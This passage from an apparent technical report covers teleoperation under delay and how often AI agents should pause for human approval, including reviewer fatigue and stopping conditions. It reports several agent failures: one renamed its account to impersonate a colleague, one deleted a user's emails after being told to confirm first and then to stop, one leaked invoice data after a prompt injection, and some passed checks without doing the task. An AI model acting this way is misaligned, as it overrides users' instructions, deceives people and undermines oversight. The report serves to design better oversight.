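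Contact limits move-and-wait in a different way, because a small error in position can produce a large force. Black's operators sometimes moved the control to a point below the surface of the table. The remote arm then pressed down so hard that it could not move sideways, and without force feedback the operators could not feel the problem. They could waste several moves and waits before they noticed. Even when something seemed wrong, they sometimes hesitated to lift the arm because they feared losing a good position.

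Black recommended a simple visual display of force, which would warn the operator without the instability that delayed force feedback can cause. He also recommended a brake on the control, because the operators found it hard to hold their hands still for 3.5 seconds, and even breathing could spoil a precise alignment. Move-and-wait depends on the machine stopping, and here the machine stayed still only if the operator did. A brake on selected joints would also let the operator keep a good alignment in one direction while correcting another.

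The next move cannot correct some errors. If a peg lands 3 centimetres from its hole, the operator can pick it up and try again, but a surgeon cannot undo a cut in the wrong place. The formula for the shrinking error applies only if the operator can continue the job after every mistake. Before an irreversible move, the operator has to stop while the possible error is still harmless, even if a larger move would usually succeed. The same reasoning applies to how much an AI agent should do between approvals.

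### What happens when operators cannot wait

In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* (2014), Korte, Nair and colleagues tried to suppress move-and-wait by setting the pace for their operators. They wanted to know how much delay remote surgery could tolerate, but used an industrial arm and a simple test course. Operators steered the tip of the arm through eight small gates, set at two heights around a square with sides of about 10 centimetres.

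In the main experiments, twelve men completed the course with added delays of 0 to 2.5 seconds, in half-second steps. The video link added another quarter to half a second. At first the operators could take as long as they liked. From an added delay of 1.5 seconds, they generally began to pause between movements to let the picture catch up, giving up speed to stay accurate. Their path errors then fell or stopped rising as expected, while completion times generally kept increasing.

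The researchers then set a 90-second limit. A beep and an on-screen signal marked when operators should pass each gate, which left them little time to stop and look. Path errors were higher than in the unpaced trials and rose more steadily with delay. The pacing pushed most operators to choose speed over accuracy. Some still paused, which kept them accurate but made them miss the time limit.

The experiment by Korte and colleagues provides moderate evidence that waiting protects accuracy, but only a rough measure of how much. Across all twelve operators, errors in the paced trials did not differ significantly between delays. Only those with experience of remote control or three-dimensional video games showed a significant difference, making larger errors at delays of 1.5 seconds and above than at 1 second and below. Even in that group, the average error rose by only about 15 percent over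 the whole range of delays. The paced trials also came last, and hurrying could reduce accuracy even without a delay.

Korte and colleagues placed the threshold for acceptable delay at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Other researchers have seen people adopt move-and-wait at much shorter delays. *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* reports that many participants in a robotic surgery experiment did so at delays of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. According to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, delays above 0.2 seconds can lead to the same strategy in remote driving.

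The speed of the operator's corrections may explain part of the gap. In the simple model of continuous steering, control becomes unstable at a delay of about 0.3 seconds if the operator corrects fast enough to close the visible distance in a fifth of a second, and at about 1.6 seconds if closing it would take a full second. Quick, fine work would therefore become unstable at much shorter delays than slow tracing. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

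Some people don't find the strategy at all. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) asked beginners to guide a robot arm by moving their own arm in the air. The tasks were to put foam blocks in a bin, stir in a cake pan and trace handwriting. When the robot was slow, people quickly learned to adjust their movements. When it was fast but started up to 0.75 seconds late, they found no strategy to overcome the longer delays. These participants had only one to three practice runs, far less practice than Black's students had, and stirring and tracing offer no natural place to stop. This suggests that designers should not count on every user to discover move-and-wait under every kind of delay.

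Waiting also fails when the scene changes by itself. Korte and colleagues give the example of sudden bleeding, which could cover the surgical site during a delay of only half a second. A remote driver has a similar problem, because the car keeps rolling while the driver waits for the next picture. Engineers can build the alternation between moving and waiting into the controls instead of leaving it to the person. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) propose an automatic "act-and-wait" controller that works on top of the remote driver's steering to keep the delayed system stable.

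## How much an AI agent should do between approvals

An agent that asks permission for every tool call uses move-and-wait with very small moves. Ferrell's equation, which adds a fixed time for each wait, applies here with the person's response time in place of the signal delay. The web-shop agent needed about fifteen tool calls to repair the faulty postcode rule. If the owner takes 20 seconds to notice, read and answer each request, approving every call adds five minutes to a job the agent could otherwise finish in one or two. Stopping after every fifth call adds only one minute, as long as the owner can judge five calls as quickly as one.

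Larger steps save time only while errors are easy to fix. If the agent misunderstands the problem on its second call and the owner first looks after the fifteenth, the agent may have to repeat the last thirteen. The best step size therefore depends on how much effort a check takes compared with fixing an error found late.

### A square-root rule for step size

The rule below is this report's own illustration, and nobody has tested it on AI agents. Suppose each check takes a person *c* seconds, however much the agent has done. Each action has a probability *p* of introducing an error, and each action done after an error takes *r* seconds to redo. The agent does *k* actions between checks.

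Spread over the whole step, the check costs *c*/*k* seconds per action. The chance of an error somewhere in the step is about *pk*, provided this is small. The error is equally likely to occur anywhere, so on average about *k*/2 actions follow it and need redoing. The expected rework is therefore *pk* · *rk*/2 per step, or *prk*/2 per action, and the total is

cost per action = *c*/*k* + *prk*/2

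The first term falls as the steps get larger, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

*k* = √(2*c* / (*pr*))

If a check takes 60 seconds, one action in a hundred introduces an error, and redoing an action takes 10 seconds, the best number of actions between checks is √1200, or about 35.

| Actions between checks | Checking, per action | Rework, per action | Total |
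|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 s | 0.05 s | 60 s |
| 10 | 6 s | 0.5 s | 6.5 s |
| 35 | 1.7 s | 1.75 s | 3.5 s |
| 70 | 0.9 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

Doubling or halving the best step size adds only about a quarter to the cost, so rough estimates of *c*, *p* and *r* are good enough. Because of the square root, step size should grow more slowly than reliability. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors should take steps only ten times as large.

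John Young published a very similar rule in 1974 for long-running computer programs, which save their state at intervals so that a crash does not destroy all their work. If saving takes *s* seconds and crashes come every *M* seconds on average, the best interval is about √(2*sM*). The two rules match if redoing an action takes as long as doing it. In the example, errors then come every 1,000 seconds on average, and Young's formula gives √(2 · 60 · 1000) = 346 seconds, or about 35 actions of 10 seconds each. The main difference is that somebody has to find an agent's error, which spoils the work done after it, while a crash is obvious at once and destroys the work done before it.

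In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed model for AI agents. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a separate error rate to each of the agent's actions. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected time.

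The researchers tested the model with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. This probably overstates the benefit, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks on those runs would only add time. The experiment also had no group that approved every action.

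Those accuracies were much lower than the accuracy in the example above. The shopping agent got 87.5 percent of its actions right, and redoing an action took 20 seconds. If a check took 10 seconds, the square-root rule would give a step of about three actions for shopping and about five for the other two tasks.

### Longer steps and early errors

A person usually needs more time to check 35 actions than to check one, but that doesn't necessarily make smaller steps better. If reading takes *b* seconds per action, a check of *k* actions takes *c* + *bk* seconds. Reading then adds *b* seconds per action at any step size, so the best step size stays the same. Smaller steps are better only if reading time grows faster than the number of actions, for example because the reader has to compare each change with all the others. If this added *k*²/20 seconds to each check, or about a minute for 35 actions,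 the best step would fall to about 24 actions.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the average check was 38 percent shorter when people checked along the way, because they only had to consider the latest actions. This shows that longer steps take longer to check, but it doesn't show whether checking time grows faster than the number of actions.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every action. In practice, one false assumption by the agent can lead to ten wrong edits. *p* should be the rate of first errors only, because the rework term already covers the errors that follow from them. Counting all ten edits as separate errors would make *p* ten times too large and the steps about a third of the right size.

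Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that early errors often go uncorrected. They traced 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error that a check could have found before the run failed. A language model did the annotation, and the sample contains only failed runs, in which an early fault had more time to do damage, so the study does not show that agents make more errors early on.

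Checking also saves the most time when an error comes early. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, intermediate checks cut total time by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. It would be reasonable to check the plan or the first few actions and then let the agent do more between approvals, especially on an unfamiliar task.

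### Where deployed agents stop

Most agents in use in 2025 took far fewer than 35 actions at a time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed agent builders from July to October 2025. Sixty respondents with an agent in production or a pilot reported how many steps it ran before a person intervened. For 68 percent it was at most ten, and for 47 percent it was fewer than five.

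In separate interviews, teams said they set these limits deliberately because tasks were complex and the agents' plans were unpredictable. With a 60-second check, the square-root rule would give ten actions between checks if about one action in eight introduced an error, or if only one in a hundred did but each later action took two minutes to redo. Builders may also have considered factors other than time. The respondents probably came largely from the researchers' networks, and models have improved since the survey, so the 68 percent figure describes one group of builders in 2025.

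Counting actions is only one way to decide when an agent should ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews research systems and products that use other methods. IsolateGPT groups related actions into one request. ACE asks the user to approve an abstract plan instead of each step. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve its plan and, later, the finished code change. The code editor Cursor asks only when it estimates that an action is risky enough.

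### What reviewers miss

The calculation so far assumes that a check finds every error. But evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that people often approve requests without examining them. Claude Code originally asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

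Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. The same article reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People may read plans more carefully than single commands, but plans may also be wrong more often.

Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because most testers missed the command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users.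 Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change.

A missed error survives until a later check finds it. If each check finds an existing error with probability *q*, the error lasts for an average of 1/*q* − 1 further steps, and the best step becomes

*k* = √(*c* / (*pr*(1/*q* − ½)))

When *q* is 1, this is the original rule. In the 60-second example, the best step falls from 35 actions to 20 if a check finds half of the errors, and to about 9 if it finds 13.6 percent. A less reliable reviewer should therefore check more often. However, the formula treats *q* as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that checking more often could make the reviewer less reliable.

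Improving each check may be a better response. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 960 decisions about requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55 percent of the requests that broke a restriction and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who saw the restriction and a summary linking the request to the agent's earlier steps approved 24 percent and took 33 seconds.

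With the same *p* and *r* as before, the adjusted rule gives a step of about 10 actions for the quick check and about 20 for the slower one. Both take about 3.3 seconds per action in total. The slower check would therefore halve the number of interruptions without taking more time overall. This comparison is only illustrative, because the unsafe requests in the study were deliberate violations rather than ordinary mistakes.

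Some users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, which some users preferred to answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains.

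### When more approvals give less protection

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring actions run and sends the others to a person. The probability that this person catches a dangerous action after *n* reviews is

*q*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review. From the 65th review onwards, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

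When the guard sends more actions to the human reviewer, fewer dangerous ones get past the guard, but each extra review makes the reviewer less reliable. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are dangerous. If the guard sends 30 actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of those 9, the reviewer stops about 8. If the guard sends all 100 and the reviewer catches only 60 percent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 6.

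Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions and varied the guard's threshold:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people. Turan says it follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that finding the real curve would require a human study. The percentages in the table would probably be different in ordinary work. Turan chose difficult actions and judged 83 of the 125 to need approval or blocking, a far higher proportion than most agents would produce. The simulated reviewer also starts perfect and never recovers with rest.

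The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the assumption that reliability falls as requests accumulate. But these testers started at about 17 percent, while the model starts at 100 percent. Fewer requests would prevent some of the decline in reviewers like them, but would not make their judgement good.

### Approving everything, or only what looks risky

If people cannot examine every request carefully, a system can ask about fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of doing this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

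One group approved every action. In another, a language model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant for approval. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
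| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection because participants mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant.

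The result for model screening is harder to explain by fatigue. The model sent participants all seven unrequested actions but only three of the necessary ones. These participants had fewer harmless requests to read and spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the group that had to review every action, but they still did not block more. In such a short session, people may have approved unrequested actions because they seemed useful. For example, when the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 30 of the 34 people who had to review every action approved the call.

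None of these experiments compared approval of a whole plan with approval of each action. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people pay attention when asked to approve a plan, but it does not show that plan approval leads to better outcomes.

Anthropic's auto mode takes most routine decisions away from the user. Anthropic describes three tiers of actions. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model that can block them. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the job, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to involve the user.

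In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It caught 83 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

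### Actions that need their own stop

The square-root rule treats every error as a certain amount of work to redo, which makes no sense for an action that nobody can undo. For such an action, the owner needs to know whether a separate stop is worth its cost. Let *L* be the loss if the action is wrong, measured in seconds of work. A stop just before the action is worthwhile if

*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*

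If a check takes 60 seconds, the error rate is 1 percent and the reviewer catches every error, stopping for approval saves time on average when a mistake would take more than 100 minutes to fix. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the threshold is 200 minutes. An email with the wrong price to every customer could easily take the shop owner longer than that to sort out, whereas a bad edit in a test copy would take a few seconds to undo.

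The number of actions is a poor guide to where these stops belong. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the trouble. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account name. Rolling back can also add to the damage, because a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made.

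*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview or approval for high-impact actions, and only a log and a later check for low-risk navigation. Its examples overlap with the actions that Anthropic's auto mode blocks by default. Together they suggest a separate stop for the following, whatever the average step size:

- deleting or overwriting something that has no backup
- transferring money or placing an order
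- sending messages, files or data to other people, or publishing them
- using passwords or access keys that the user did not provide for the task
- changing permissions, or turning off logs and safety checks
- changing a live system or anything that other people share

A designer can remove the need for some of these stops by making the action reversible. The agent can save an email as a draft or move a file to a recycle bin. The system can also enforce a delay before sending.

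A list of action types will still miss harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into the file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong. Just before sending is the right point to stop for approval, but the stop helps only if the reviewer can see where the file's contents came from.

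People may also want a say in choices that are not dangerous. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an agent asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but participants were still frustrated when it chose among several valid options without consulting them. Pausing for such choices protects the user's preferences, which the error rate and the amount of rework do not measure.

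The software has to enforce these stops, because the agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, has such a stop by default. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but they must ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

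## Commands the machine completes on its own

Under move-and-wait, the operator checks the result of every movement, whereas under supervisory control the remote computer does most of this checking. The simplest command that lets it do so is a guarded move, such as "lower until contact", which includes a stopping condition.

### How a guarded move works

Brooks and Sheridan wrote several programs for SUPERMAN that combined guarded moves. The most sophisticated one screwed a bolt into a nut:

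1. The operator brings the hand to the bolt and starts the program.
2. The arm turns the bolt through a full circle while the computer checks the twisting force. If the force is too high, the threads have crossed and the attempt has failed.
3. The arm pulls back on the bolt. If it meets little resistance, the threads have not caught, which is also a failure.
4. If the bolt holds, the arm keeps turning it until the twisting force reaches a set tightness.
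5. The computer returns control to the operator.

An operator doing this by hand through a delay would have to stop after each part of a turn to see what had happened. The program removes those waits because the force readings go to a computer that controls the arm directly. The operator still waits out the full delay, but only once, at the end.

In *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, NASA engineers Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues compared three ways for Robonaut, a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands, to grasp a handrail like those outside the International Space Station. In the first two, a person controlled the robot's hand, first with no delay and then with a round-trip delay of two seconds. In the third, the robot found the rail with its stereo cameras, approached it, chose a grip and checked its sensors to confirm its hold.

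| | Time to grasp | Peak force | Force added up over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, no delay | 25 s | 117 N | 542 N·s |
| By hand, 2-second delay | 48 s | 137 N | 1,308 N·s |
| Robot on its own | 35 s | 28 N | 330 N·s |

A person is faster than the automatic grasp when there is no delay, but the delay added 23 seconds to the manual grasp. That is about ten waits by Ferrell's equation, with 0.2 seconds of reaction time per wait. With a ten-second delay, ten waits would bring the manual time to about two minutes, while the automatic grasp would need only one wait and take about 45 seconds.

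The robot used less force because its controller measured the contact force and yielded to it. The operator had only a picture to go by and pressed hard even without a delay. Local sensing can therefore make a job gentler as well as faster if the machine can sense something the operator can't.

### McCandlish's three subroutines

One of the earliest tests of the idea gave a less favourable result. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a simple manipulator on a PDP-1 computer at MIT. The screen showed a pair of fingers, a block and the ground with a hole in it. The operator had to put the block in the hole, using two knobs to set the speed of the fingers and switches to open and close them. A run failed if the fingers crushed the block or touched the ground.

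Three automatic subroutines could take over the parts that needed precision:

- "Grasp and lift" closed the fingers, used touch sensors to centre them on the block, and raised it.
- "Lower and search" looked for the hole by touch. It lowered the block to the ground, recorded the height, lifted the block and tried again further along. When the block sank below the recorded height, it was in the hole.
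- "Lower and release" lowered the block until it rested on the ground, opened the fingers and moved them clear.

The program updated 15 times a second, so a subroutine could react to a touch in a fifteenth of a second. At the longest delay, the operator could not see that touch until 12.8 seconds after it happened.

Two students, D.B. and K.C., tried the subroutines with no delay and with the 12.8-second delay. McCandlish counted each change of a knob or switch as a command and averaged the results over ten or more successful runs in each condition. D.B. did the delayed task by hand both before and after working with the subroutines.

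| Delay | Subroutines | D.B.: time | D.B.: commands | K.C.: time | K.C.: commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 s | 20.0 | 91 s | 22.0 |
| None | All three | 140 s | 18.7 | 129 s | 17.1 |
| 12.8 s | None | 260 s, later 210 s | 32.2, later 30.3 | 230 s | 24.2 |
| 12.8 s | All three | 207 s | 20.5 | 286 s | 16.4 |

With the delay, the subroutines cut the number of commands by about a third for both students but did not reliably save time. D.B. was much faster than in his first manual runs but only 3 seconds faster than in his later ones, and K.C. was 56 seconds slower. With no delay, the subroutines made the job take about 50% longer, which irritated both students.

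Ferrell's equation suggests that the problem was how often the operators still waited. The extra time caused by the delay, divided by 13 seconds (one delay plus one reaction), gives a rough count of the waits. D.B. made 13 waits by hand, or 9 in his later runs, and about 5 with the subroutines. K.C. made about 11 by hand and 12 with the subroutines, so he seems to have waited just as often even though he sent fewer commands. McCandlish also observed that the operators still waited between moves. A subroutine makes a wait unnecessary, but the operator has to trust it enough to go on without looking.

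The students said they would have liked an occasional snapshot while a subroutine was running, to assure themselves that it was doing the right thing and not wasting time. They also found the delayed task much easier with the subroutines and seemed less strained. McCandlish concluded that the subroutines helped mainly by lightening the perceptual burden.

Supervisory control also took more training than manual control. The students still had to judge distances and timing to bring the fingers near the block or the hole, though at first they assumed they only had to press switches. The simulated block bounced by a different amount each time, which made the early subroutines unreliable until McCandlish added a feedback loop to correct for it. Once D.B. was used to the subroutines, he objected to working through the delay without them. He failed ten times while completing ten manual runs, compared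 with four before, although McCandlish found no statistically significant difference in errors with and without subroutines.

The experiment had only two subjects, both students, who were told to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry, so it can't settle whether subroutines save time. It is better evidence that using fewer commands does not necessarily reduce the number of waits.

### The SUPERMAN experiments

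Brooks and Sheridan's experiments covered more tasks and more kinds of manual control, but used a real arm with no delay. They compared supervisory control with four manual modes. Two were master-slave modes, one with force feedback and one without. The other two were rate-control modes, in which the operator set the hand's speed with a joystick or a set of switches. The operators watched on television, with one or two camera views.

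Brooks and Sheridan reduced the work to 680 runs with seven subjects. Four were well trained, with about 20 hours of practice each, two were beginners with three hours, and the last was Brooks himself, with more than 200 hours. Only Brooks performed the valve and digging tasks.

| Task | What the operator still did | Manual modes faster than supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a tool from a rack | Pressed a button | Master-slave with force feedback |
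| Return the tool | Pressed a button | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Remove a nut | Placed the hand on the nut | Master-slave with force feedback |
| Open or close a valve | Lined the hand up with the valve | None with one camera view; the simpler modes with two |
| Sort 13 blocks into two buckets | Placed the hand over each block and chose the bucket | Both master-slave modes |
| Dig simulated soil | Placed the shovel | Both master-slave modes |

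Supervisory control helped most with the tool rack, because the rack was always in the same place and the computer could do the whole job. It helped least with sorting and digging, where a person with a master arm could make quick, loose movements and did not need to feel the forces. Brooks and Sheridan's conclusion that supervisory control improved on every manual mode except master-slave with force feedback is therefore too broad to cover sorting and digging.

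Supervisory control generally produced fewer errors, and none in digging. But it added a new kind of error to the sorting task. Operators occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the machine then correctly carried out the whole subtask they had commanded, sending a block to the wrong bucket.

The computer was slower than a person with force feedback, although in principle it should have been at least as fast, since it could copy the person's best path. Brooks and Sheridan explain that it lost time converting coordinates, calculating paths and processing sensor readings. People also adjusted their movements as they went, while the program followed more rigid paths. Beginners gained more from supervisory control than trained operators did, which suggests that it partly replaces manual skill.

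For the nut and valve tasks, Brooks and Sheridan calculated the supervisory control time by adding the time a person took to reach the nut or valve by hand to the computer's fixed time for the rest. Nobody ran either whole task under supervisory control, so the totals leave out any hesitation or waiting at the handover, which is what slowed McCandlish's students. The tool, sorting and digging tasks do not have this problem, though the digging result comes from a single run of about nine scoops for each manual mode used to place the shovel.

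After the experiments, Brooks and Sheridan noticed that they had given operators rests between manual runs, because the operators complained of fatigue and boredom, but had run the supervisory trials back to back without complaints. This comparison was unplanned, but it fits McCandlish's finding about the operator's load. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, a preliminary evaluation of another system, also reports that people preferred supervisory to manual control, and in that case supervisory control was faster too.

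### A day's work at a time on Mars

Operators routinely send a Mars rover its plan for a whole day. They have little choice but to delegate this much, because the communication delay is long and the rover can exchange large amounts of data with Earth only at certain times of day. Hambuchen and colleagues consider a whole-day plan excessive for a robot on the Moon, where the delay is only seconds.

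In a typical cycle, the team on Earth studies the latest pictures and measurements, decides where the rover should go and what it should examine, and writes a sequence of commands. Engineers check the sequence, partly by simulation, before sending it. The rover carries it out over the Martian day and then sends back its data, usually through an orbiting spacecraft.

During a drive, the rover can use stereo cameras to look for rocks and steep ground and choose a path around them. Its software also monitors quantities such as tilt and motor current. If one of them passes its limit, the rover stops, keeps itself safe and waits for instructions.

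If a rover stops at a limit an hour into its drive, it may lose the rest of the day, because nobody on Earth will see the problem until the next data arrive. It still makes sense to err on the side of strict limits, because the team can make up lost days but can't recover a rover lost to a limit that was too loose.

### Stopping conditions for AI agents

An AI agent closes a local loop whenever it reads the result of one tool call before making the next. To turn an instruction into something like a guarded move, the person must add stopping conditions. The web-shop owner could write: "Correct the postcode rule. Change only the files for the order form. You have finished when the form accepts all 50 good addresses on this list and rejects the ten bad ones. Stop and report if a previously passing test fails, or after 30 minutes."

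| Type of condition | SUPERMAN | Web-shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The bolt reaches the set tightness | The form gives the right answer for all 60 addresses |
| Expected failure | The bolt is hard to turn at first | A test that used to pass now fails |
| General limit | A maximum force on every joint | A maximum time, cost or number of tool calls |
| Outside protection | A fuse for each joint | File permissions that the agent cannot change |

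The table is an analogy, but its last two rows suggest a useful division between a program's own conditions and safeguards that apply to every program. The bolt program's conditions applied only to bolts, but SUPERMAN also monitored the force on every joint whenever the computer was moving the arm. If the arm hit something, the computer sounded an alarm, backed away to relieve the force and waited for the operator. The fuses were a further safeguard that worked even if the software did not. Brooks and Sheridan fitted weaker ones for inexperienced operators.

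The same layers are possible for an agent. Developers in the KAIST study already gave pieces of work explicit end conditions. As with approvals, the most important conditions belong in software rather than in the instruction. Software can enforce a spending limit or a list of permitted files, and it can run the tests itself and reject the work until they pass. The owner can also use weaker "fuses" for an agent new to the job.

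McCandlish's students wanted to see what a subroutine was doing, but they did not need it to stop. An agent can meet the same need by posting a short progress note after each stage and continuing to work. The owner can read or ignore the notes without delaying the job.

### When the instruction is unclear

McCandlish imagined a remote machine that would carry out an instruction if possible and otherwise request another. His subroutines could not request anything, and SUPERMAN could request input only in situations its programmers had anticipated, such as a collision or a missing program. An AI agent can ask a question at any time, but it has to notice that it needs to ask one.

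If the shop owner tells the agent to "clear out the old orders", the agent could archive them or delete them. Both actions might use permitted files, pass every test and cost almost nothing, so no stopping condition would apply. The KAIST study and *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* both describe agents that guessed at missing details like this one, but neither shows how often this happens.

To test whether an agent asks for clarification only when it needs to, evaluators can give it the same task in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary detail removed. If the agent asks a question about the complete version, it causes an unnecessary wait, and if it doesn't ask about the incomplete version, it is guessing. Both rates matter because an agent that always asks would never guess wrongly but would bring back all the waits that the larger command was meant to remove.

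Whether the agent should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with a separate stop before a risky action. If there is a 30 percent chance that the owner meant "archive", and undoing the deletion would take 20 minutes, then guessing "delete" wastes six minutes on average, so a question that takes the owner one minute to answer is worth asking. If the agent could reverse its choice in ten seconds, it would do better to guess and mention the choice in its report.

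An agent that spreads five questions over an hour may have to wait for answers five times, but it waits only once if it asks them all at the start. It cannot foresee every question, but it can look for gaps in the instruction before it changes anything.

### What a stopping condition misses

A stopping condition catches only what its author foresaw and the machine can sense. SUPERMAN's valve program, for example, had the arm open a valve half a turn at a time until the twisting force passed a set level. The program then treated the valve as fully open and displayed "VALVE OPEN". A valve jammed halfway would resist in the same way, so the operator would see the same message.

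The nut program had the opposite weakness, because it treated low resistance as a sign that the nut was free. The hand would also meet little resistance if its fingers had slipped off the nut. It would then move to the box and open its empty fingers, and the program would finish normally.

The same kind of gap trapped a rover on Mars in April 2005, when Opportunity drove into a ripple of soft sand. Its wheels kept turning as commanded, but the rover barely moved and dug itself in. It was not tilting dangerously and had not hit a rock, and on that drive the software was not checking whether the turning wheels were moving it forward. The team needed more than five weeks to free it. Afterwards, they regularly used a method that measures how far the rover has moved by comparing camera images taken during a drive.

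In all three cases, the machine measured something that normally goes with the result instead of the result itself. Software tests have the same weakness. The order form might accept all 60 addresses on the list and still reject every postcode from a region the list left out. An agent may even pass a check without doing the task at all, and then the check is worse than having none because it makes the owner less vigilant.

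A second, independent measurement can close such a gap. The valve program could have counted the turns, because a valve that stops after two turns instead of eight is probably jammed. For the order form, the software could place a test order from each region and confirm that it arrives in the shop's records. The second check has to be able to fail when the first one passes. Another test that the agent writes from the same list of addresses will repeat the omission.

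General limits help with problems that nobody foresaw. SUPERMAN's force limit worked whether the arm had hit a wall, a tool or another part of the vehicle. A time limit would also stop an agent that was stuck for a reason its owner had not considered. It would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong records in the first minute, so irreversible actions still need their own approval.

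## Predictive displays in teleoperation

A guarded move lets the remote machine finish a task without the operator. It helps less with work that needs a person's judgement throughout, such as steering round rocks, because the operator still sees a delayed picture. A predictive display uses a model to show the expected result of a command before the real feedback arrives, so the operator can steer by the model instead of stopping to wait after every move.

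### How the display works

Suppose an undersea vehicle travels at 0.5 metres per second and the round-trip delay is 4 seconds, half in each direction. The operator's picture is 2 seconds old, so the vehicle is already 1 metre further on. It will cover another metre before a command sent now can reach it. For steering purposes, the vehicle is therefore 2 metres ahead of where the picture shows it. A predictive display draws it at that point:
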